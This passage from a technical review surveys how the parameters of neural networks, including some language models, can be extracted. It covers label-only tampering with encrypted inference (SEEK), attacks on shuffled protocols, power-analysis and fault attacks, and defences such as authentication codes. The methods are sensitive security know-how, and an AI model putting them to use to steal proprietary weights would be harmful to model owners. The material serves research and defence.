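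However, the attack needs logits, and the deepest network it had been used on had ten layers, according to Chen and Fan. Their method, SEEK, needs only labels and avoids the numerical errors that very deep networks cause.

### How SEEK measures a hidden value from labels

SEEK adapts the safe-error attack, a technique for attacking chips. The attacker disturbs one step of a secret computation and checks whether the final result is still correct. If it is, the disturbance made no difference, which can itself reveal something about the secret.

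A label is a poor detector of disturbances because it changes only when one class's score overtakes another's. The client therefore starts by creating a near tie between the two highest scores. It finds two sets of shifts that produce different labels, then repeatedly halves the distance between them until the scores are almost equal. After that, nearly any change that reaches the scores will break the tie.

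To check whether two classes are still tied, the client adds a tiny amount to one class's score in one query and to the other's in a second query. It can do this because the scores enter the final step of the protocol as secret shares. If each class wins when the client raises its score, the tie holds.

Now the client can measure a hidden value $y$. Suppose $y$ is positive. The client subtracts $\eta$ before the ReLU and adds $\eta$ back afterwards:

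$$\mathrm{ReLU}(y-\eta)+\eta = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } \eta \le y,\\ \eta & \text{if } \eta > y.\end{cases}$$

As long as $\eta$ is no larger than $y$, the two shifts cancel and the rest of the network receives the same value as before. Once $\eta$ exceeds $y$, the ReLU returns zero, the shifts no longer cancel, and the tie breaks. The client finds $y$ by searching for the value of $\eta$ at which this happens.

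In $2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-1)$ with $x = 1$, the hidden value is 2. Subtracting 1.5 before the ReLU and adding it back afterwards leaves this value unchanged, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Doing the same with 3 raises the value to 3, because the ReLU outputs 0. The tie between labels therefore breaks once the shift exceeds 2, whereas for the equivalent $\mathrm{ReLU}(6x-2)$ it would break once the shift exceeds 4, so labels are enough to distinguish the two versions.

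If $y$ is negative, the ReLU already returns zero, and one shift is enough. The client adds $\eta$ before the ReLU, and the output doesn't change until $\eta$ exceeds $-y$. The client can check whether $y$ is negative by testing a small negative shift.

### From hidden values to weights

The client can also choose what goes into a layer. It adds a large negative number to every value before the previous ReLUs, which makes all their outputs zero, and then adds whatever outputs it wants. For a layer that computes $y = wx + b$, it first sets every input to zero and measures

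$$b = y.$$

It then makes a single input nonzero, with a value $x$ of its choice, and measures $y$ again. The weight on that input is

$$w = \frac{y-b}{x}.$$

In the example, an input of 0 gives $y = -1$, so the bias is −1. An input of 1 gives $y = 2$, so the weight is (2 + 1)/1 = 3. The other version would give a bias of −2 and a weight of 6.

Convolutional layers make this easier because the same kernel is applied at every position in the image. The client measures a bias at all positions at once, so a failed test disturbs the scores more and is easier to detect. To measure the weights, it places the nonzero inputs one kernel width apart, so that each weight appears many times without overlapping the others. Where max pooling comes before the ReLU, the client lowers the competing values far enough that the one it wants to measure is the maximum.

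The client can make each of these measurements without knowing anything about the later layers, as long as their output changes when the shifts fail to cancel. It can therefore measure the layers in any order, or several at once, and unlike in the plaintext attacks, an error in one layer doesn't spread to the next.

### Results on ResNet-18

Chen and Fan tested SEEK on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, trained on ImageNet. The victim returned only labels. SEEK used 45.8 queries per parameter on average. The mean relative error was $6.68 \times 10^{-6}$ for biases and $4.35 \times 10^{-5}$ for weights, or about 0.0007% and 0.004%. (The paper's abstract gives a looser figure, less than 0.03%.)

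The number of queries is close to the expected 40. Halving a range 20 times narrows it to a millionth of its width, and each halving takes two queries to check for a tie.

| Attack | Type of service | Answers | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Plaintext | Logits | About 12 |
| Ito and colleagues | Plaintext | Labels | About 390,000 |
| Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues (2021) | Hybrid protocol | Logits | $1/n_c$ |
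| Chen and Fan | Hybrid protocol | Labels | 45.8 |

The difference in scale is even larger than it appears in the table. ResNet-18 has more than 800 times as many parameters as Ito and colleagues' victim models, which had about 14,000.

The weight errors tended to be larger in layers closer to the output, except in the last layer. Chen and Fan explain that near the output, a disturbed value occasionally changes both tied scores by almost the same amount, so the tie remains even though the cancellation has failed, and the client overestimates the threshold. Repeating the measurement from a different tie reduces the problem.

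The experiment ran on a PyTorch implementation of ResNet-18, and the paper doesn't describe testing the method through an actual encrypted protocol, so it is better evidence that the method is accurate than that it is practical. At 45.8 queries per parameter, extracting the whole network takes about 536 million queries. *DELPHI*, by Lehmkuhl, Srinivasan and colleagues, reports that one query to a different network, ResNet-32, took about 82 seconds and 600 megabytes under Gazelle. At that rate, 536 million queries in a row would take about 1,400 years and transfer 320 million gigabytes. Delphi's faster handling of linear layers cut the time per query to about 13 seconds, which still adds up to about 220 years.

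Later protocols are faster, and a client with many accounts could run queries in parallel. It could also extract only part of the model. A convolutional layer with 3-by-3 kernels and 64 channels on either side has 36,864 weights, which would take about 1.7 million queries to recover. At 13 seconds per query, a thousand parallel connections would finish in about six hours. The server would receive an enormous number of requests either way, though encryption would hide their contents.

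### How exact is the copy?

Chen and Fan classify SEEK as exact extraction, although the measured values are slightly off. At the average relative error, the client's measurement of a 0.02 weight would be off by about 0.0000009.

In a real protocol, the client might be able to remove this error too. The server rounds its weights, and with 18 binary places the possible values are about 0.0000038 apart. A client who measured 0.02 that precisely could round to the nearest possible value and recover the exact number the server uses. With the average error, this works for weights up to about 0.04. For larger weights, the client would need more precise measurements, which it could get by repeating them or choosing a larger input $x$, since any error in $y$ is divided by $x$.

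Even with perfect precision, the client cannot separate two linear steps that have no ReLU between them. It cannot reach the values in between, so it recovers only the steps' combined effect. In ResNet-18, a normalisation step follows each convolution, multiplying every channel by one number and adding another. If the convolution's weight is 3 and normalisation multiplies by 2, the client measures 6, which could also be 6 times 1. Many owners merge the two steps before deployment, and then the server holds only the merged weights. But someone who wanted to continue the owner's training with normalisation in place would need the separate values.

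The last layer has a different gap. Its outputs are the class scores, and a label depends only on the differences between them. The client can set the layer's inputs to zero and find shifts $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ that make two classes tie:

$$b_1 + \delta_1 = b_2 + \delta_2.$$

This gives the difference between the two biases, but adding 5 to every bias would give the same result. The weights from each input feature are also known only up to a common constant. ResNet-18's last layer has 512 input features and 1,000 classes, so 513 of these constants remain unknown in a layer with 513,000 parameters. A service that returned logits would reveal them too.

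The client is given most of the architecture, so the attacks do not have to recover that part. SEEK takes the kernel sizes as input, and Xu and colleagues assume that both parties know the whole architecture.

On the other hand, shifts expose some parameters that don't affect any ordinary answer. In the earlier example

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 1\big), \qquad w \le 0,$$

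no ordinary query reveals $w$, because the units on either side of it are never active together. A tampering client sets the output of $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ to 0 and that of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ to 1. The outer unit's hidden value is then $w - 1$, which is −2 if $w$ is −1 and −1,001 if $w$ is −1,000. Dead units give up their weights in the same way, as long as something in the network listens to them. If all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, no shift to it can ever break a tie, so its incoming weights stay hidden.

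| What a plaintext service leaves undetermined | With a tampering client and label-only answers |
|---|---|
| Order of the units in a layer | Determined, because the client shifts values by position |
| Scale of each ReLU unit | Determined, because the client adds a known amount |
| Weights into a unit that no input switches on | Determined, if the unit has outgoing weights |
| Weight between two units that are never active together | Determined, if the later unit can affect the label |
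| Overall scale of the class scores (label-only access) | Determined, because the client can shift the scores |
| Constant common to all last-layer biases, or to all weights from one feature | Undetermined |
| Separate weights of adjacent linear steps | Undetermined |
| Weights into a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero | Undetermined |

Shifts also break the sign symmetry of tanh networks. If the client adds 1 to the hidden value, $v\tanh(wx+b)$ becomes $v\tanh(wx+b+1)$, while the version with opposite signs becomes $v\tanh(wx+b-1)$. But SEEK could not exploit this difference directly, because its paired shifts cancel only where the activation function is a straight line. Chen and Fan expect SEEK to work for Leaky ReLU and similar functions, and for swish, which is smooth but nearly straight over part of its range.

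A client who knows how the model was trained may be able to narrow the last layer's gap. As in a linear classifier, gradient descent on the cross-entropy preserves the sum of the weights from each feature to all the classes, while weight decay steadily shrinks it. After long training with weight decay, each sum should therefore be close to zero. A client who chose the 512 constants to make the sums zero would probably come close to the owner's weights.

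## Which encrypted protocols leak parameters, and which prevent it

The tampering attacks work because a hybrid protocol passes hidden values through the client, even if only as random shares. Parameter exposure depends on whether the client can read those values and whether it can change them without the server detecting it, rather than on encryption itself.

| Type of protocol | What the client sees of the hidden values | Can it change them undetected? |
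|---|---|---|
| Whole network under encryption | Nothing | No |
| Hybrid protocol without checks | Random shares | Yes |
| Hybrid protocol with authentication codes | Random shares | Almost never |
| Client computes the nonlinear layers | Every value | Yes |
| The same, with shuffling | Every value, in a secret order | Yes |

### Running the whole network under encryption

Each operation on a homomorphically encrypted number adds noise, which eventually makes the number unreadable. Fully homomorphic encryption solves this with bootstrapping, a slow step that reduces the noise. The server can then run an entire network without the client's help, so the client only sends an encrypted input and decrypts the answer. The client holds no share of any hidden value that it could shift, so it can only query the model.

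The drawback is speed. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) found that bootstrapping took 63 to 82% of the running time in Orion, a system of this kind. Graphics processors have since made larger models feasible. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.8 seconds for the language model BERT-Base, and 43 seconds for Llama3-8B to process a prompt and produce its first token. The paper explicitly excludes model stealing from the threats it considers, because the client receives the model's outputs.

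Narasimhan (2026), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, demonstrates how much those outputs can reveal. A hospital wants risk scores from a laboratory with a secret formula, which multiplies four biomarkers by weights and adds a bias. The hospital sends encrypted biomarkers and decrypts the score. If it sends four zeros, the score is the bias $b$. If it sends a 1 for biomarker $j$ and zeros for the rest, the score is

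$$w_j + b.$$

Five queries recovered all five parameters to within $1.2 \times 10^{-13}$, the precision of the encryption scheme. This counts as exact extraction only because a linear model has no symmetries. The same five queries would also work against a plaintext service.

Narasimhan lists some partial defences. The laboratory could add noise to the scores or limit the number of queries, though only a limit below five would fully block this attack. It could also split the decryption key so that several parties must approve each answer, but this helps little if they approve every request. A nonlinear formula would make extraction harder, but only slightly for logistic regression, because the client can undo the final function, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

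Full encryption may make some deep networks harder to extract. CKKS, a common scheme for encrypted arithmetic, cannot compute ReLU directly, so the server uses a polynomial that approximates it. A polynomial has no sharp bends, so critical-point attacks would not work on it without changes. But other schemes compute ReLU exactly with encrypted lookup tables.

### Jumps caused by wraparound

Secure computation can also make a network easier to extract, even if the client sees only the answer, because hidden values wrap around at a limit. For example, if the limit is 1,000 and the numbers from 500 to 999 stand for −500 to −1, a hidden value that rises from 499 to 500 becomes −500. The output of a smooth activation function such as GELU then drops from about 499 to about 0.

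*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these jumps in place of the critical points that smooth networks lack, and reports recovering all the parameters of networks with smooth, unbounded activation functions. Unbounded functions probably matter because they let hidden values in later layers grow large enough to wrap around, whereas tanh keeps its outputs between −1 and 1. Asselineau and colleagues had already attacked many smooth networks without wraparound, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the earlier method needs very precise outputs and may recover only some of the parameters.

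Wraparound can also break the scale symmetry of ReLU networks. At $x = 84$, both $2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(6x-2)$ would return 502 without wraparound. In the first network, the hidden value is 251, which is within the limit, so only the final result wraps, to −498. In the second, the hidden value is 502, which wraps to −498 before ReLU turns it into 0. A client with ordinary query access could therefore tell the two networks apart.

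The server cannot read encrypted inputs, so to reject oversized ones it would need the client to prove that each input is within the normal range.

### Detecting a shifted value

Client-malicious protocols keep the client involved in the computation but detect tampering. The server chooses a secret random number $\alpha$, and the protocol computes an authentication tag $\alpha x$ for every hidden value $x$. The client and server hold secret shares of both $x$ and its tag. If the client adds $\beta$ to its share of $x$, it must also add $\alpha\beta$ to its share of the tag to avoid detection, but it can't compute $\alpha\beta$ without knowing $\alpha$.

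For example, suppose numbers wrap around at 997 and $\alpha$ is 123. A hidden value of 2 then has the tag 246. A client that raises the value to 3 must raise the tag by exactly 123, and it has a 1 in 997 chance of guessing that number. With a typical 44-bit limit, the chance is at most about 1 in 9 trillion.

Before the client gets its answer, the two parties combine all the mismatches between values and tags into one randomly weighted sum. If the sum isn't zero, the server withholds the answer. SEEK compares the labels that different shifts produce, so it would have no labels to compare. The client can still use any attack that works on a plaintext service.

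At first, these checks added a lot of computation and communication. According to Xu and colleagues, MUSE (Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2021) needs at least 15 times as much of both as Delphi, which has no such checks. Nearly 99% of MUSE's communication comes from the nonlinear layers. SIMC (Chandran and colleagues, 2022) reduced the communication for common activation functions by a factor of 28 to 33 and made the whole protocol at least four times as efficient.

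Xu and colleagues' protocol, SIMC 2.0, uses the fact that ReLU multiplies a number by 1 if it is positive and by 0 otherwise. The garbled circuit only computes the 1 or 0, and a more efficient method does the multiplication. Together with faster linear layers, this made SIMC 2.0 between 2.3 and 4.3 times as fast as SIMC on several standard image classifiers.

CRISP, by Fang and colleagues, replaces the garbled circuits with function secret sharing, which splits a function such as ReLU into two keys. Each party applies its key to a masked copy of the hidden value, and the two results add up to the function's output. CRISP also saves work in the linear layers by using CKKS's ability to encrypt complex numbers. It puts the hidden value in the real part and its tag in the imaginary part, so a single multiplication by the weights updates both.

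The table gives the cost of one prediction. Preparation is the work that the parties can do before the client has an input.

| Network and stage | SIMC | CRISP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, handwritten digits: preparation | 266 MB, 4.26 s | 5 MB, 1.45 s |
| 2 layers, handwritten digits: prediction | 174 MB, 8.26 s | 49 MB, 4.66 s |
| 7 layers, CIFAR-10: preparation | 4,063 MB, 32.81 s | 78 MB, 16.37 s |
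| 7 layers, CIFAR-10: prediction | 2,244 MB, 34.51 s | 136 MB, 22.44 s |

The comparison is with the original SIMC, so it doesn't show whether CRISP is faster than SIMC 2.0. Someone also has to create CRISP's function keys honestly. Fang and colleagues suggest a partly trusted dealer, an independent third party, or an additional secure protocol between client and server, which would presumably add overhead.

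CRISP's numbers wrap around at a power of two, whereas SIMC's wrap around at a prime, and this weakens CRISP's tags. For example, if numbers wrapped around at 1,000, which is also not prime, a client that shifted a value by 500 would have to shift the tag by 0 if $\alpha$ is even and by 500 if it is odd, so it could guess correctly half the time. Fang and colleagues solve this by computing with $s$ extra bits, which reduces the chance of successful cheating to $2^{-s}$. Their experiments used 32-bit numbers, so the figures in the table may not account for the extra bits.

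### A leak that authentication codes would miss

Fang and colleagues also describe how SIMC could leak hidden values to a client that changes nothing. In a garbled circuit, each wire carries one of two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. The client sees a label but doesn't know which bit it represents. SIMC adds a pointer to each label, which shows the client which encrypted entry to open next. The server assigns the pointers at random, so they reveal nothing as long as it builds a new circuit for every prediction.

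Reusable garbled circuits save the work of garbling a new circuit for each input by using the same labels for many inputs. If SIMC used them, the same pointer would stand for the same bit every time. By comparing many runs, a client could learn what the pointers mean and read the numbers that enter and leave each nonlinear layer. The tags would not reveal this, because they only detect changes to the data.

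Those numbers are also the inputs and outputs of the linear layers, so extraction becomes linear regression. Least squares recovers each layer's weights and biases in the server's own order and scale. This is exact extraction, up to rounding, if the layer's inputs vary in enough directions. A dead unit's outgoing weights would stay hidden because the unit always outputs zero.

This weakness depends on an optional optimisation, and SIMC's security proof covers only the basic protocol. Fang and colleagues' least-squares experiment supports only the regression step. They infer the leak from an argument about the pointers.

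### Showing the client hidden values on purpose

If the client decrypts every hidden value and applies ReLU itself, the server doesn't need bootstrapping, but each layer becomes a linear model that the client can query directly. Biswas and colleagues point out that the client can then extract the layer's weights and biases exactly. An input of zeros returns all the biases, and an input with a single 1 returns one column of weights plus the biases. Extracting a layer with $d$ inputs takes $d+1$ queries, however many units it has.

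BAYHENN, a 2019 system, tried to hide the weights with noise. It ran several randomly altered versions of the network and combined their predictions, so the client saw only the hidden-layer values of noisy copies. The paper justified this with the learning-with-errors problem, which means solving a system of linear equations whose answers are slightly wrong. Much of modern encryption relies on this being hard.

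*Learning Model with Error* (Wong, Ma and colleagues, 2020) showed that the argument doesn't hold for BAYHENN. A client that followed the protocol could recover every parameter of a single-layer model. With more queries, or by breaking the protocol, it could recover a whole model as good as BAYHENN's approximation of the original network. The argument probably fails because the learning-with-errors problem is hard for numbers that wrap around, but with ordinary numbers a client can largely remove random noise by collecting more equations.

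Language models raise a similar problem when the client runs some of the layers and the server runs the rest. In the protocol from *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024), the client sends the server a hidden state instead of tokens. A dishonest client could send a state that no text would produce and learn the weights from the answers. If the server ran only the last layer, $z = Wg$, a client could set one entry of $g$ to 1 and the others to 0 and read off a column of $W$. This was not possible in the attack on OpenAI's models, where the attackers did not control $g$. The proposed solution requires cryptographic proofs that the client's inputs are honest, and the protocol stops if a proof fails.

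*SLIP-SEC* also splits a model between two parties. Its protocol provably protects the private part if the split itself is safe and the other party follows the rules.

### Shuffling the hidden values

SAFHIRE, Biswas and colleagues' own system, also lets the client compute the nonlinear layers, but the server sends each layer's outputs in a secret random order. ReLU treats every number separately, so the client doesn't need to know the order. When the client sends the numbers back, the server restores the original order and computes the next layer. SAFHIRE was up to 7.6 times as fast as Orion.

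The shuffling is meant to restore the ambiguity about unit order that exists in a plaintext service. Biswas and colleagues argue that a layer with 512 outputs has 512! possible orders, far too many to try. They accept that a client could recover the first layer's weight matrix with its rows in an unknown order. For later layers, where the server also rearranges the inputs, they expect the client to learn only a histogram of the weights.

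But most attackers don't need the order of the units, since a reordered copy is still functionally equivalent. The protection therefore depends on whether the client can work out which weights belong to the same unit.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, prove that $d+1$ queries to a layer with $d$ inputs always reveal the sorted list

$$\mathrm{sort}(W_{:,i} + b)$$

for every column $W_{:,i}$ of the weight matrix. They use the same queries that extract an unshuffled layer. The encryption adds some noise to the answers, but the correct values are multiples of a known step. For the client to decrypt them correctly, as an honest client must, the noise has to be less than half a step. Rounding therefore removes it completely, and sorting removes the effect of the shuffle.

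Consider a layer with two inputs, three units and no biases:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ -1 & 4 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input $(1,0)$ returns 3, −1 and 2, and $(0,1)$ returns 0, 4 and −2, each time in a random order. The client learns that the columns contain {−1, 2, 3} and {−2, 0, 4}, but not that 3 and 0 belong to the same unit. There are six ways to pair the two lists, and they generally give different functions.

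Kim and Lee ran the attack with real encryption on a ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters. They recovered the sorted columns of all 21 convolutional layers without error in 5,712 queries, or one for every 47 parameters. SEEK needs far more queries, but it recovers each weight in its original position. If the server also rearranges a layer's inputs differently for each request, the client cannot choose which column it tests and must keep querying until it has tested every column. For the widest layer, with 576 inputs, this raises the number of queries from 577 to about 5,400.

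### What sorted columns are worth

Sorted columns are an exact property of the parameters, but they don't form a model that can make predictions, so they meet none of the four objectives of model stealing. ResNet-20's first layer has 27 columns of 16 weights each. If the weights within each column are all different, the sorted columns can be combined into units in $(16!)^{26}$ ways, about $10^{346}$.

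However, the sorted columns are enough to identify a model. Kim and Lee trained 20 ResNet-20 classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, and could use the first layer's sorted columns to distinguish all of them. They also correctly matched 15 fine-tuned models to the models they came from. An attacker who learned in this way that a service runs a lightly modified public model could download the public version and start from a very close copy.

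The benefit for task accuracy is less convincing. Kim and Lee trained substitutes on a victim's scores for 5,000 images. Adding the recovered column lengths (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) as a training target raised accuracy from 71.58% to 74.66%, but column lengths from an unrelated model raised it to 74.02%. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing the typical column lengths of a trained network rather than the victim's particular ones.

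Adding more noise would not fix the scheme. With 100 times the noise that correct decryption allows, Kim and Lee still identified all 20 models, and a test network's accuracy stayed at 82.2%. With 1,000 times the noise, identification fell to chance, but accuracy also dropped to 59.0%. Biswas and colleagues had also cited a differential-privacy guarantee, which limits how much an output can reveal about the input. Kim and Lee object that this guarantee is about distinguishing two inputs to the same model, whereas keeping a model secret requires that a client cannot distinguish two models.

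Biswas and colleagues describe how a client can also learn more than the sorted columns in the first layer, by using the biases to identify units. Suppose the three units in the example had biases of 10, 20 and 30. The client queries $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$. The unit with bias 10 returns 10, 13 and 16. Because these values are evenly spaced, the client can pick them out of the shuffled answers and conclude that the unit's first weight is 3. Repeating this for the second input shows which weights belong to the same unit.

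Even without biases, a query that uses both inputs can reveal which weights belong to the same unit. The input $(1, 100)$ returns 3, 399 and −198 in some order. Since $399 = 4 \cdot 100 - 1$, the weights −1 and 4 must belong to the same unit. This works only if wraparound does not make different pairs indistinguishable. For 4-bit weights, a factor of 16 and an 8-bit range would be enough. Overlapping pairs of inputs might then let the client reconstruct whole units, although repeated weights would make some of them ambiguous.

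Li and colleagues attacked shuffled language models and showed that a client can assemble a working network. Their client put more than 98% of the hidden values in a consistent order. The stolen copy of Pythia-70m had a perplexity of 44.46, compared with 31.81 for the original, and brief further training reduced the copy's perplexity to 32.43. Apart from errors in the weights, such a copy is functionally equivalent to the victim. Li and colleagues expect these errors to grow with model size.

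The two teams disagree about whether Centaur, a protocol for language models, is also at risk. Li and colleagues include it among the protocols that show shuffled values to the client. Kim and Lee write that Centaur keeps its intermediate values hidden and that their attack therefore doesn't apply.

Kim and Lee also name Gazelle and Delphi as examples of designs that avoid the problem because their clients have no columns to sort. But neither protocol authenticates its shares, so both are open to tampering.

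## Exact recovery from hardware leakage and faults

A chip that runs a neural network computes with the weights in the order and at the scale the owner saved them. An attacker who measures or disturbs this computation can therefore distinguish parameter settings that no one can tell apart by querying the model. A client who tampers with an encrypted protocol can do the same. The hardware attacker needs physical access to the chip, which is easy to get if the owner sells the model inside a camera or a drone.

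### Testing guesses against a signal

A chip's power consumption and electromagnetic emissions depend slightly on the bits it is handling. Attackers often assume that the signal varies with a value's Hamming weight, the number of ones in its binary form. A recording of the signal during one run is called a trace.

Suppose the chip multiplies a secret weight by the known inputs 1, 3 and 5. If the weight is 3, the products are 3, 9 and 15, which contain 2, 2 and 4 ones in binary. If it is 5, the products are 5, 15 and 25, which contain 2, 4 and 3 ones. A signal that peaks at the third input favours a weight of 3. Real signals are noisy, so an attacker using correlation power analysis records many traces, calculates how well each guess's predictions correlate with the measurements, and keeps the best guess.

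A unit adds up its products one at a time. Once the attacker knows the first weight, they can predict the running sum for every guess at the second, and so on through the network. A 16-bit weight requires at most 65,536 guesses. When a product appears in the trace shows the weight's position, so the attacker also knows the order of the units.

In 2019 Batina and colleagues used electromagnetic measurements to recover whole networks from small processors. The recovered weights were off by 0.0025 on average, about the error that rounding every weight to two decimals would cause. A copied digit classifier was right 98.15% of the time, compared with 98.16% for the original.

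Jagielski and colleagues classify this attack as functionally equivalent extraction, as does *SNIFF*, but the label doesn't fit well. The copy's outputs are only close to the victim's, so it doesn't meet the strict definition. The attack also reveals the order and scale of the units, which functional equivalence doesn't determine. "Exact extraction with a mean weight error of 0.0025" would describe it better.

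### Reading every bit

Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, recovered a 32-bit weight exactly from real measurements. They recorded 50,000 traces from a small Arm processor running networks with known random weights, to learn what signal each Hamming weight produces. They then loaded a network with a fixed weight of 1.43, which the chip stores as roughly 1.42999995. The attack recovered all 32 bits in 99% of trials with 171 traces, and in every trial with 263 or more.

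That was a single weight, the first in the first layer, where the attacker chooses the number it is multiplied by. The researchers also used the same board for learning and attacking, which avoided differences between chips.

In one run, seven traces were enough to rule out the 1,024 32-bit numbers nearest the true weight, but 1/256 of the true weight remained the best guess until trace 446. The earlier example shows why. Doubling the weight from 3 to 6 doubles the products to 6, 18 and 30, but they still have 2, 2 and 4 ones. Floating-point numbers store the power of two in a separate exponent, so doubling a weight changes only a few bits. The networks $2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(6x-2)$ are therefore hard to tell apart by this method too, although enough traces will distinguish them.

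Graphics processors are harder targets because they do many calculations at once. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) reports extracting 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image classifier on an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots. The parameters were 16-bit numbers, and the hardest to recover needed up to 20 million traces. Collecting the traces took ten days, and each weight then took six minutes to calculate. At that rate, five million weights would take 57 years on one machine, though an attacker could divide the work among many.

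In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that now do most of the matrix multiplication on Nvidia's processors. They recovered all 288 weights of one layer in a small network, using about 100,000 traces on average. The weights were 8-bit integers, so each had only 256 possible values. The attackers isolated one weight at a time by setting other inputs to zero. In exploratory work, they also found signs that the radio emissions of a graphics card running a small language model depend on the model's weights.

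A digital connection makes exact recovery much easier because it carries the actual bits of each weight, so the attacker doesn't have to average out noise or guess. In many computers, the main processor sends the weights to the graphics card over a connection called PCIe. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Hermes Attack*, recorded this unencrypted traffic while the victim classified a single image. Only 1 to 2% of the packets were useful, and the researchers had to work out Nvidia's undocumented formats to find them. They reconstructed three image classifiers, each within 5 to 17 minutes, with the same parameters as the originals and an architecture that does the same computation.

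### Flipping a sign

In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs the computation, for example with a laser or an electromagnetic pulse, and compares the result with the normal one. The stated goal of *SNIFF*, short for "sign bit flip fault", is exact extraction. The attacker flips the sign of one product in the last layer and observes how the probabilities change.

Let $I$ be the input to the weight $w$, $p$ the normal probability of the class that $w$ feeds, and $\tilde p$ its probability after the fault. The fault replaces $Iw$ with $-Iw$, which lowers that class's logit by $2Iw$ and leaves the other logits alone. It follows that

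$$w = \frac{1}{2I}\ln\left(\frac{1/\tilde p - 1}{1/p - 1}\right).$$

If the image has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse, and a weight of 0.5 into "cat" has an input of 1, the fault lowers the cat logit from 2 to 1. The probability of "cat" then falls from about 67% to 42%. With unrounded probabilities, the formula returns the original weight, 0.5. The same method works for biases.

The effect of a flip depends on the weight's actual value, so it also reveals the constant common to all the weights from one feature. Even a client who tampers with an encrypted protocol cannot recover that constant from labels alone.

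*SNIFF* reports weight errors of at most $10^{-13}$ for 11 image classifiers, under favourable assumptions:

- The owner took a public network and retrained only its last layer. The attacker knows all the earlier layers and can calculate every $I$.
- The service returns probabilities, and the experiments used 64-bit numbers throughout.
- The attacker can flip exactly the sign bit they want. The experiments modelled these faults in software.

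The attack therefore recovers one layer, and the public model supplies the rest, including the order and scale of the hidden units. Ordinary queries could recover most of even this last layer. For a network based on ResNet-50, with 2,048 features and ten classes, the method uses 20,490 faults, one per parameter. But an attacker who knows the features could solve for the layer with about 2,049 suitable queries, up to one unknown constant per feature and one for the biases. One fault would determine each constant, so 2,049 faults should be enough.

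The formula is exact if the arithmetic is exact, but 64-bit numbers near 0.02 are only about $3.5 \times 10^{-18}$ apart, so an error of $10^{-13}$ spans nearly 30,000 of them. If the owner had stored the weights as 32-bit numbers, which are about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ apart at that size, the attacker could round to the right one.

### Why the last bits are hard to read

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, asked whether power analysis could recover every weight of a trained network under ideal conditions. They simulated an attacker who sees the noise-free leakage of every running sum. The victim was an eight-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with about 550,000 weights, stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers.

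In the same kind of simulation, fewer than ten traces were enough to recover the full key of AES, a standard cipher, but some of the classifier's weights were still wrong after 150,000 traces. The first layer was easy to recover exactly, but errors persisted in several deeper layers.

One cause is rounding, because a 16-bit number between 8 and 16 can change only in steps of about 0.0078. If the running sum is 8, adding a product of 0.5 gives 8.5. If the weight is one step larger and the product is 0.5005, the sum still rounds to 8.5, so both guesses produce the same trace. As a unit adds more products, its running sum tends to grow and the steps get coarser. For the second weight in a sum, the true value and its closest competitor already gave identical sums on about half of the inputs, and for late weights the share approached 100%.

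The other cause is that multiplication and addition spread a small change too little. In AES, a nonlinear step scrambles the key with the data, so a guess that is wrong by one bit gives quite different predicted signals and can soon be ruled out. In a network, a slightly wrong weight produces a slightly wrong sum, which often has nearly the same bits. Fillo and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the simulation because they attacked the first product, before any accumulated sum could hide its last bits.

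Deeper layers are also harder to recover because their inputs vary less from one image to the next, and the attacker needs that variety to tell the guesses apart. Natural photographs worked better than random inputs for this reason.

Noise makes exact recovery much harder. Qaiss and colleagues chose a noise level at which their simulation roughly matched the *BarraCUDA* results, with about 86% of first-layer weights exactly right. That test used random weights and gave the attacker the true values of all earlier weights. When the network was trained and the attacker had to rely on their own earlier guesses, they recovered only 33.9% of the first layer and 1.74% of the second exactly, using 12.24 million traces. The figures depend on an estimated noise level, but they suggest that the published successes on graphics processors would not extend easily to whole trained models.

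### When the last bits matter

No number of queries can reveal the order of a layer's units. But the last bit of a weight is stored in the chip's memory, and an attacker who can't read it from the power signal may still find it in the PCIe traffic.

Power analysis cannot recover some bits, even in principle. If a weight's input is always zero, the weight never changes the running sum, so no number of traces will reveal it. The same is true of a last bit that rounding removes on every input. Neither the weight nor the bit affects the network's outputs. Rounding effectively creates new symmetries, where different weights compute the same function on that chip but would compute different functions in exact arithmetic.

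The last bits of a stolen model's parameters hardly affect its accuracy. In *SNIFF*'s tests, copies whose parameters were correct to two decimal places were as accurate as the originals. In Qaiss and colleagues' simulation, 5,000 noise-free traces were enough to match the victim's accuracy of 84.45%, even though many recovered weights were slightly wrong. Small errors tend to disappear as they pass through the network, because rounding removes them or a ReLU turns both the correct and incorrect values into zero.

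With 6,000 and 7,000 traces, the copy's accuracy dropped sharply because the attack made a larger mistake, reversing the signs of all the weights feeding one class. When all the inputs to a unit are positive, this reversal adds or removes one sign bit in every sum, and a constant difference does not affect the correlation the attack relies on. A few labelled images for each class were enough to find and correct the mistake.

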